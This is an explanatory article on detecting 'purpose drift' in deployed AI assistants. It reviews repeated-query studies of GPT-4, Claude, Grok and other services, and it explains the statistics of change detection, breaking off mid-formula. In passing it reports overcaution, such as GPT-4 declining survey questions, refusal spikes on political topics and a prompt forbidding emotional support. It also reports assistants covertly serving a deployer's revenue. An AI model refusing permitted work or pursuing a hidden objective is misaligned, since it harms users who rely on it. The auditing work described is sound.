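# Using archived behaviour to detect when a deployer has changed an AI system's purpose

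## What counts as a deployer changing a system's purpose?

Most people who use an AI language model reach it through a product made by a company that didn't train the model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write replies. The organisation that trains it, the developer, commonly rents it to other companies. A company that builds the model into a product, such as a shop's help desk or a clinic's website, and controls how it behaves there is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A deployer can change its product's purpose without telling anyone, and the people who rely on the product may have no evidence of the change except its current answers and any earlier ones that someone saved.

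An insurer might put an assistant on its website and tell visitors that it will find the best policy for them, whether the insurer or a competitor sells it. If a consumer group later notices that the assistant recommends the insurer's own policies more often than it used to, the group may suspect that the insurer has changed the assistant to favour them. That is plausible, since Practice Fusion, a medical-records company, once took money from an opioid maker to shape the alerts its software showed doctors. But the insurer may simply have cut its prices, making its policies the best choice for more visitors.

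### The layers between the model and the customer

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given text. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. If the insurer fine-tuned the model on transcripts of its best salespeople, the model would pick up their habits as well as their product knowledge.

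A deployer can also change the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before the customer's message, usually out of the customer's sight. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited system prompts from 88 commercial products and described the system prompt as the primary mechanism by which companies turn a general model into a particular product. Adding one sentence, such as an instruction to mention the insurer's own policy first, could affect every later conversation.

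Retrieval software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. If the insurer removes competitors' brochures from the store, the assistant's answers contain much less about competitors, even if the system prompt is unchanged. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as one that fetches live quotes, and the order in which such a tool lists its results may affect what the assistant recommends. Filters inspect the customer's message or the draft answer and block or rewrite it. Routing software decides which model or configuration handles a request, so two customers who use the same product and ask the same question may get answers from different systems.

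A downstream layer is anything between the trained model and the user, including fine-tuning that the deployer adds. The model and its downstream layers make up the served system, which answers the user.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer; everyone, if the developer publishes them |
| Fine-tuning | Deployer picks the examples; developer often runs the training | Deployer, and the developer where it hosts the training |
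| System prompt | Developer and deployer, each adding its own part | Each party sees its own part; users seldom see any |
| Retrieval | Deployer | Deployer; users see only the sources an answer cites |
| Tools | Deployer, often with outside suppliers | Deployer; a supplier sees calls to its own tool |
| Filters | Developer and deployer | Whoever runs them; users may notice a refusal |
| Routing | Developer, deployer or a reseller between them | Whoever runs the router |

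Most of the difficulty comes from the right-hand column. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which each company adds instructions without seeing the others' and, in some arrangements, no single party is well placed to know the full set. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how it wants its models to behave, similarly concedes that companies building on its models may not know what system messages OpenAI has inserted, and that users may not know about either party's instructions. Asking the assistant is not much help. *Position is Power* cites a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggests to deployers, which tells the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are confidential.

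Disclosure of system prompts is growing slowly. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), most developers keep their prompts confidential, some publish certain prompts voluntarily, and some governments require vendors to disclose them for compliance. But a published system prompt does not reveal the system's retrieval, tools, filters or routing.

The terms are also easy to confuse because sources use them differently. OpenAI uses "developer" for the company that builds on its models, which is the deployer in the sense above. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a "provider" under the EU's AI Act develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its authority. Under these definitions, the imaginary insurer could well be a provider.

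### Declared purpose and effective objective

A system's declared purpose is what the deployer has told users, customers or regulators the system is for. The declaration may run to many pages. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) notes that leading developers around the world have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points to two commitments that work as declarations of purpose: never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. The insurer's declaration is one sentence on a web page. "Best policy" could mean the cheapest policy or the one with the widest cover, so a wider range of behaviour fits this declaration than would fit a more precise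 one.

A system's effective objective is the goal that best explains its choices, whatever its declared objective. This definition doesn't assume that the system wants anything. If the assistant recommends the insurer's policy even to customers for whom a competitor's is cheaper and covers more, "sell our policies" explains its choices better than "find the best policy". When the insurer's policy is the best one available, both goals lead to the same recommendation, so that recommendation doesn't help show which goal the system is following.

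Purpose drift is a change in the effective objective, away from the declared purpose, after the deployer first described the system or a regulator approved it. Despite the name, it can happen suddenly, for example through a one-line edit. An assistant that favoured the insurer from its first day has not drifted, because the declaration was false from the start. Comparing its old answers with new ones would not reveal this. Such a comparison uses an archived baseline, which consists of preserved past answers and the questions, settings and dates that a tester needs to repeat the test.

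The EU's AI Act includes a similar concept, "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as an unplanned change, made after a system reaches the market or enters service, that affects the system's compliance with certain of the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose covered by the original assessment. For purpose drift, a promise to customers is enough to establish the original purpose, even without a prior assessment.

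### Changes that resemble drift

An assistant's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading the excess on a policy (the part of a claim that the customer pays), should help and hurt every insurer's policies more or less at random, whereas a changed objective produces errors that regularly benefit the same party. Accidental errors can also be lopsided, for instance if the model has better documents on the insurer's own products. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly distinguished misaligned goals, as when a user asks for a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes all the files, from execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose. The revision of October 2026 put both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, would have kept them separate. The older division is more useful for detecting drift.

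A change in style is easier, in principle, to rule out as a change of purpose. A chattier assistant that recommends the same policies to the same customers has the same effective objective. OpenAI allows context to shift an assistant's tone, while holding that truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. But a warmer manner can also be a sales technique, so a tester has to check which policy the customer ends up with.

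Outside events can also change what a system recommends. If the insurer lowers its premiums, the quote tool returns lower numbers and an impartial assistant will recommend the insurer more often, even though the assistant's aim hasn't changed. If the insurer instead stops the tool from fetching competitors' quotes, it has changed the layer itself. Both events can produce the same recommendations, so an archive of answers is much less useful if it doesn't include the prices at the time.

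In the research literature, "goal drift" means something different: an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) strays from its instructed goal during the task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over inputs of more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). All the agents tended to drift more when the task required adapting over a long stretch and when adversarial pressure pushed against the goal. No one has reconfigured the system in such a case, and a new conversation starts without the drift.

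In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents running a simulated hedge fund were good at keeping to their profit goal under pressure, but they often adopted the drift of a weaker agent when given its record. A router that hands conversations from a small model to a larger one might cause this repeatedly, and from outside it would look much like purpose drift. Testing with an empty conversation helps to distinguish inherited drift from purpose drift.

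### Customisation, and three hard cases

Deployers are supposed to change how models behave. Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies building on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to those constraints. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a deployer sets up an algebra tutor that must give hints and withhold the full solution. A student who demands the solution does not get it, which serves the product's purpose of teaching.

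The developer's rules also don't determine whether the insurer has gone too far. The 2025 Spec forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers as a goal of their own, but a deployer's instruction to sell its own goods is treated like any other. OpenAI also lets a deployer override the default of objectivity and acknowledges that users may not know it has done so, though its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception. An archived baseline can show that the insurer's assistant changed, but the change is a departure only because of what the insurer promised.

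Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to sell the house brands, and customers know this. OpenAI's Spec has a very similar example, in which an agent for "Acme store" must steer customers towards Acme's products. OpenAI considers it proper for the agent to decline to sell a competitor's product and offer Acme's instead. The effective objective and the declared purpose both favour the shop, so there is no drift. If the shop had once advertised impartial comparisons but plainly announced the switch beforehand, this would be an open change of purpose, and the assistant would be judged against the new declaration from that date. A new clause deep in the terms and conditions is a much weaker announcement, and reasonable people will disagree about how prominent an announcement needs to be.

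Lin and colleagues instead ask whether an instruction works against users' interests. They found at least one instruction that three experts unanimously agreed did so in 34 of their 88 products. The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts, so the share may not hold for products in general. An instruction can also work against users from the day of launch, so finding one doesn't show that a product has drifted from its declared purpose.

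The health assistant is a harder case. Suppose its deployer promises to help people understand symptoms and find suitable care, then changes many of its answers after a patient comes to harm, making it refer people to a doctor much sooner. If the extra caution rises with the danger to the patient, the purpose is the same and the deployer has only changed its view of which mistakes are worse. If the assistant now refuses harmless questions because any answer might turn up in a lawsuit, protecting the company explains its choices better than helping patients does. Lin and colleagues give a real instruction of the second kind, which forbids emotional topics and, if users persist, adds "DO NOT offer guidance or support". Counting refusals would not distinguish the two versions of the health assistant. That would require checking which patients it turns away and what it offers them instead.

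In the last case, a companion app, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, loses its intimate features. Users may feel that the deployer has replaced someone they knew. If the company sold the app as a romantic partner, removing these features without notice departs from the declared purpose, even if the new version is safer. If it sold the app as a friendly listener, the removal may leave the purpose intact. Drift is therefore separate from harm, and an app can also keep to its declared purpose and still worry people. For example, Lin and colleagues placed this prompt in a grey area: "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." The instruction fits a promise of constant company, but it would also suit a deployer that wanted more hours of use.

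### Three claims to establish

To show that the insurer caused purpose drift, an investigator has to establish that the served system changed, that its effective objective changed, and that the deployer's layer caused the change. Each claim depends on the one before it, but evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

To detect a change in the served system, the investigator puts probes, which are fixed test questions, to the assistant and compares the answers with the archived baseline. Some difference is normal, because models often answer the same question differently on two tries. Every such test also has a minimum detectable drift, the smallest change it would usually find, so a weak test that finds no difference is poor evidence that nothing changed. Even a real and large difference may only mean that the insurer's supplier has installed a newer model that writes better and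 reads policies more carefully, which may leave customers better off.

To detect a change of objective, an investigator needs conflict probes, which are prompts where serving the user and serving another party require different answers. For example, the investigator can describe a customer for whom a competitor's policy is plainly better and see what the assistant recommends. If the wording of every answer changed, that would be strong evidence that the system had changed but almost no evidence that its objective had. The objective can also change while the text stays nearly identical, with only one name in the recommendation replaced.

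Even a clear shift towards the insurer's policies does not show that the insurer caused it. The developer's new model might be biased towards well-known brands, the firm supplying the quote tool might have begun to take commissions, or somebody might have planted promotional text in a document that the retrieval step finds. The answers could look alike whatever the cause. Identifying it requires other evidence, such as a replay, in which the investigator runs an old configuration again and changes one layer at a time, or an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who did or changed what. Deployers do alter these layers while a product is in service, as xAI did with the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, but this only makes the insurer's layer a plausible cause.

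The investigator also cannot establish a change of purpose from the deployer's instructions alone. A leaked prompt with a new line favouring the insurer's policies would show what the insurer attempted, but models do not always comply. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models struggle with complex constraints, particularly in long dialogues. Because the definition depends on what the served system does, a change can also meet it without bad intent. For example, an employee who deletes competitors' brochures because they are out of date, and forgets to replace them, can cause purpose drift.

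## What have repeated tests of the same AI service found?

Since 2020, researchers have sent the same questions to a commercial AI service on different dates and compared the answers. They have found many changes to these services, including some that the companies never announced.

### Speech and image services, 2020 to 2022

Before chatbots, companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM rented out models that recognised spoken words or judged whether a review was positive. Customers reached them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) ran the same datasets through these services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021, so any change in accuracy had to come from the services. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 service-dataset pairs, sometimes for the worse. The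 accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7 points on one set of spoken digits, partly because the newer version more often labelled "four" as "five".

A year later, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) published *HAPI*, an archive of 1,761,417 predictions from such services, and found shifts in more than 60% of 63 pairings. They also counted how many individual predictions had changed, which differed greatly from the change in accuracy. On one set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4 points between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its predictions changed, probably because the update fixed some errors and introduced others. Similarly, the insurer's assistant could recommend the right policy to as many customers as before while failing a different group of them. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) addresses this problem in language models by putting each question to each version 50 times, which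 can reveal a shift on a single question that an average would hide.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of this kind is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, from March and June 2023. The researchers could therefore query the old and new versions side by side, which is closer to a replay than to a comparison with saved answers. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer, to a low 0.1. These are the results in the revised version of their paper:

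| Task | What counted | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
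| Programming problems (50) | Code that ran and passed, exactly as delivered | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia passages | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

(A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

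The two models moved in opposite directions on half or more of the tasks, depending on how one counts small changes. GPT-4 also improved a great deal on the Wikipedia questions, so the results do not show a general decline.

To see how much of the difference was due to randomness, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, nearly four times the larger rate, so randomness can't account for most of the difference. The two rates come from one model on one multiple-choice task, though, and an assistant that writes long answers at a higher temperature could vary much more. Few later studies include even this check. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language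 Models*, reviewed several of them and found none that stated the smallest drift it could detect.

### The trouble with the prime numbers

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, got most of its attention for finding that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%. Confino (2023) reported this in *Fortune* under a headline about "a simple math problem". Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save on computing costs, which OpenAI had denied. These users were in effect alleging purpose drift, from serving users to saving OpenAI money.

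Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test could not support such a conclusion, because all 500 numbers in it were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases neither version carried out the divisions. The March version listed the possible factors and then gave an answer without checking them. Its habit of guessing "prime" earned it a higher score on a test made up only of primes, although the two versions were about equally bad at the task.

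The revised paper adds 500 composites, and accuracy then falls less, from 84.0% to 51.1%, as the table shows. The June version called nearly every number composite, which gives a score of about half on such a set. The March version's remaining lead is probably partly due to easy numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5. So the same two versions of GPT-4 show a collapse, a large loss or hardly any loss, depending on the numbers tested.

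The critics' account may not be complete either. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to reason step by step, and this raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, so writing out the steps helped, at least on the easier numbers. The June version mostly left the steps out. Its average answer was 3.9 characters long, down from 638.3 in March, and its accuracy was about 51% with or without the instruction.

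The programming test had a similar weakness. The June version of GPT-4 tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, probably so that it would display properly in a chat window, and these marks stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the original paper had not checked whether the code was correct. The revised paper includes this check. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Formatting may also account for at least some of the improvement on Wikipedia questions. In one example, the March version found the right answer but put it in a format that the surrounding software could not read.

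### Behaviour versus ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can change behaviour drastically while leaving capabilities largely in place. They found no evidence in the paper that GPT-4 had lost capabilities. They also acknowledged that users may not care about the distinction, because a product that depends on GPT-4 answering in a certain way can break whether the model's capabilities or its behaviour change.

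A drop in a score is weak evidence that a system's purpose has changed. GPT-4's very short answers in June would have been cheaper to produce, which fits the cost-cutting theory, but they could also have been a side effect of fine-tuning for something else. Matei Zaharia, one of the paper's authors, confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting deliberate degradation.

A steady score doesn't show that the assistant's purpose is unchanged either. If the insurer told its assistant to push the insurer's own policies, the assistant could still get full marks on an insurance exam, because it would still be able to compare policies even though it had stopped using that ability for the customer. Tests of ability are therefore unsuited to detecting this kind of change, however often one repeats them.

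The opinion survey comes closer to showing a change of purpose. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it would decline by responding that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. The model was unlikely to have lost the ability to choose from a list of options, so OpenAI had more likely changed when it would do so. But the survey doesn't show whose interests the change served. It may have helped users by sparing them a chatbot's views on politics, OpenAI by reducing complaints, or both.

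### One model name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how ChatGPT responds to people who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories, which bears much more directly on users' interests. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations that each began with one of 14 opening messages. Graders recorded helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

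The researchers ran these conversations in early October 2025 under the API name gpt-5-chat-latest and compared them with conversations that SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, had collected under the same name in mid-August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful, by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same in the same comparison, which makes a fault in the simulated user or the grading a less likely explanation for the reversal.

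The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. GPT-5 itself graded the conversations for this comparison. Human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but their averages of 5.05 and 1.95 per turn show a much smaller gap than tenfold. They did not grade the August conversations, and each month had only 14 conversations.

OpenAI had not promised that the model would stay the same. Its documentation says the name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. An archive that recorded only the name would mix two quite different systems without any sign of it. Kirgis and colleagues did not identify the update responsible. OpenAI was facing lawsuits and press coverage over chatbots' effects on vulnerable people at the time, which makes a deliberate correction plausible. If so, the change brought the system closer to serving its users, so a large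 change in behaviour towards users need not depart from the declared purpose.

The study also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, which OpenAI had presented as versions of the same thing. For GPT-4o, human graders scored harmful behaviour at an average of 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 on the website. The model also referred users to outside help about 40 times as often on the website. A consumer group that wants to know what an insurer's customers see would do better to collect answers from the insurer's website, although this is slower.

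### Five chatbots over thirty days

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five chatbot configurations entirely through consumer chat windows: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, each configuration scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Each did this twice a day in a fresh chat, producing 16,500 judgments in total.

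The design separates several kinds of variation. Two runs of identical prompts on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude and Gemini configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the questions, which changed every day but was the same for both runs within a day. After that, except for Mistral, the answers drifted slowly, by another 0.06 to 0.14 points between runs one day apart and runs 25 days apart. Reshuffling the questions therefore made about as much difference as several weeks of drift, and a tester who saved the questions but not their order could easily mistake the effect of reshuffling for drift.

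Mistral's difference grew further, from 0.67 points to about 1.0, mostly in a single step. On September 27 the interface's incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and the next day the separate "Think" option disappeared. Mistral was moving accounts to a redesigned product in stages. From September 27 the chatbot's comments on presidential actions were about three times as long, its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its scores became milder. On five of the eight measures that Vasilyev compared, the range of daily values after the switch didn't overlap with the range before it. This is about as clear as evidence of a change gets, but Mistral's documentation doesn't name the model behind the new version, so the change could have come from the model, the instructions, the tools or a combination.

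The other two changes left fewer traces. Vasilyev also asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date after which their training data ends. On six days Sonnet 5 answered August 2026 instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less important, but its scores for presidential actions barely changed. A different model or configuration may have been running under the same name.

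Opus 5 became more neutral on five days between September 15 and 21. The share of presidential actions that it scored zero rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, from 2.5% or less on other days. The length of its comments and its reported cutoff stayed the same, and Anthropic published no revision to the model's system prompt during the experiment. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but the cause is unknown. Vasilyev picked the five days by looking at the data, which makes any pattern look stronger than it is. When all the days before the release were compared with all the days after it, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

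All the chatbots gave positive average scores to the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to both Trump administrations. During the episode, Opus 5's scores moved towards zero for all four, which narrowed the gap between the parties a few weeks before the midterm elections. Readers could interpret this as caution or as a concession to the lower-scoring side, and the scores are consistent with both interpretations.

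### Causes are mostly unknown

Larger studies have had the same difficulty. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should change with the news from questions whose answers shouldn't. This precaution would be useful for the insurer's assistant too, because the cheapest policy may change from week to week but the meaning of "excess" should not. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and tracked how much those numbers changed.

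Sudden, lasting shifts occurred on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the last has a known cause, OpenAI's replacement of one dated version of GPT-4o with another. The September 3 shift appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which the researchers measured in the same way, did not shift. This is some evidence against a fault in their measuring software, which might otherwise be suspected because rival companies seldom update on the same day. The shifts were often trivial in substance. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by saying an accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards it apologised and said it could not predict the result.

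The timing of a change in behaviour can suggest its cause but not prove it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics and recorded refusals. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1 began refusing text about Israel much more often. In early September, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing text about the subject, and a week later refusals returned to their earlier level. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, suggest that such changes may reflect companies' internal policy decisions, but concede that the data cannot prove this. Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*, asked models from three companies 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks.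 They found a small shift to the right and more hedging, often at the time of a new release.

Using a dated or supposedly fixed version is a sensible precaution but may not be enough. Anthropic says that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Yet *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a Claude model's bias halved under a fixed name while a related component stayed exactly the same. Its explanation is that the software running the model can change even when the weights do not.

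A second case is more dramatic but less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o acted as an evaluator. The average effect was 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026, but exactly zero in each of eight runs of the same protocol in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. However, the software might also have produced eight zeros if it had stopped reading the answers correctly, so this example needs more checking than the paper suggests.

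### Whom the system serves, and which answers survive

Most of these researchers measured accuracy, refusals, opinions or the movement of text. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to measuring whether the system serves its user, but they did not test cases where the user's interests conflicted with the company's.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) recorded which users get an answer. In February 2026, xAI's Grok 3 took a position on a political question in at most 8% of its answers, even after one round of pressure. After a second round, it answered 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones, higher rates than for any other users. When Grok 4.3 was given the same conversations in July, the users it tended to answer were different. An assistant could change whom it helps in this way without changing the quality of its answers. The comparison was possible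 only because the February answers had been saved, since nobody can query Grok 3 any longer.

Several of the other studies also have public archives that anyone can reuse, including the 2022 collection of predictions, the 2023 prompts and answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cen and colleagues' election answers, and Vasilyev's 16,500 judgments. Dai and colleagues released their test texts and code, along with a website that shows refusal rates over time. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result quickly because the original answers were available.

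These archives would be of little direct use to someone investigating the insurer. They record services from companies that mostly develop their own models, so they contain no baseline for an assistant that another company has built on one. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers cannot find out later how a system would have answered a question nobody asked at the time. A consumer group that starts saving answers only after it becomes suspicious may already have missed the version it needs.

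## How can a tester tell that a system has changed at all?

Suppose the consumer group happened to save 100 answers to the same question from the insurer's assistant before anyone became suspicious. Of these, 30 recommend the insurer's own policy. The group now asks the question another 100 times and gets 45 such recommendations. Someone may have changed the system, but chance could also have produced the difference, since even an unchanged assistant would seldom give exactly 30 again.

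### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

A language model gives a score to every token that could come next. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An early difference between two answers can therefore change everything that follows. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it.

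Answers at temperature 0 should therefore be identical, but commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. This shifts the scores slightly, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two scores are almost equal. The insurer's assistant could therefore give a different answer at a busy hour even though nobody had changed it.

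Engineers can prevent this by making the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slowed the software by about 34% on average, which helps explain why most providers tolerate the noise.

### Thirty recommendations against forty-five

To allow for chance, a tester usually starts with the null hypothesis that the old and new answers come from systems with the same probability of recommending the house policy. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed.

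If the null hypothesis is true, the best estimate of the shared rate is 75 out of 200, or 37.5%. The typical chance difference between two samples of 100, called the standard error, is then

√(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 15 points is about 2.2 times as large (z ≈ 2.2). Chance produces a gap of that size, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, so by that standard the assistant has changed. This doesn't mean that there is a 97% probability of a change, which would also depend on how often such assistants change in the first place.

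A permutation test gives a similar result without the formula. The tester mixes all 200 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 100, records the gap between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real gap should look like the gaps from the shuffles. In this case, about 4% of shuffles produce a gap of 15 or more. (The formula gives a slightly lower figure because it doesn't account for counts being whole numbers.) Permutation tests are common in this field because they work with any measure of difference, including ones too complicated for a formula.

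Both calculations assume that the answers are independent. If the group collected all the old answers on one afternoon and all the new ones on another, ordinary variation between days could account for part of the gap. Vasilyev's chatbots varied more between days than within a day. Collecting each set of answers over several days would help.

A test can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, which is a false positive, or it can miss a real change. A threshold of 0.05 allows a false positive 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. If the assistant's true rate rose from 30% to 45%, a comparison of 100 old answers with 100 new ones would detect the rise only about 59% of the time, so an insurer could make this change and still have about a 41% chance of passing the test. To reach the customary 80% power, the rise would have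 to be about 19 points. This is the test's minimum detectable drift, a figure that Kaplan found missing from earlier studies.

### Twenty probes instead of one

A careful group would use more than one question. Suppose it wrote 20 probes, each describing a different customer, and asked each one 100 times before and after. One probe shows the rise from 30 to 45, and the others show nothing unusual. This is much weaker evidence than the same rise when only one question was asked, because 20 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 will produce at least one false positive about 64% of the time when nothing has changed.

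*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 probes, the threshold falls to 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The p-value of 0.03 is 12 times the new threshold, and the group would have needed 51 recommendations instead of 45 to meet it.

The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. The power to detect a true rise from 30% to 45% on a given probe falls from 59% to about 20%, and the minimum detectable drift grows from 19 points to about 27. Raising the power to 80% for that rise would take roughly 310 answers per probe on each side. The group can collect more new answers, but it can't collect more old ones. With 100 archived answers per probe, even an unlimited number of new ones would give it only about an even chance of detecting the rise.

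The group could avoid much of this loss by choosing one measure in advance, such as the share of house recommendations across all 20 probes. It could also combine the p-values. Dima and colleagues use Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If all 20 probes had p-values of 0.1, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be below 0.00001. But Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, and probes sent to the same busy server may not be.

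*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines p-values using a rule that tolerates such dependence and gives the smallest p-values the most weight. It tests relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models and may secretly substitute cheaper ones. Each of its five probes asks the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours, because models have different favourites. For each probe, the test compares 50 answers from the relay with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. For the four advertised models in the cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. The test can also raise an alarm when a relay serves the right model with an added system prompt.

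Stored answers are enough to detect that one model has replaced another. But questions about an assistant's favourite colour could not show that it had begun to favour the deployer's own insurance policy, because they have nothing to do with insurance.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting recommendations ignores the rest of each answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full text. The aim was to find out whether companies that rent out Meta's Llama models were serving the published versions or had altered them to save money. The null hypothesis is that the service and the original give every possible answer with the same probability.

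The tester first puts the same prompts to both systems several times each. The next step is to measure how similar any two answers to the same prompt are. The researchers use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

The tester then averages this similarity over three kinds of pairs: two answers from the original, two from the service, and one from each. These averages give the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

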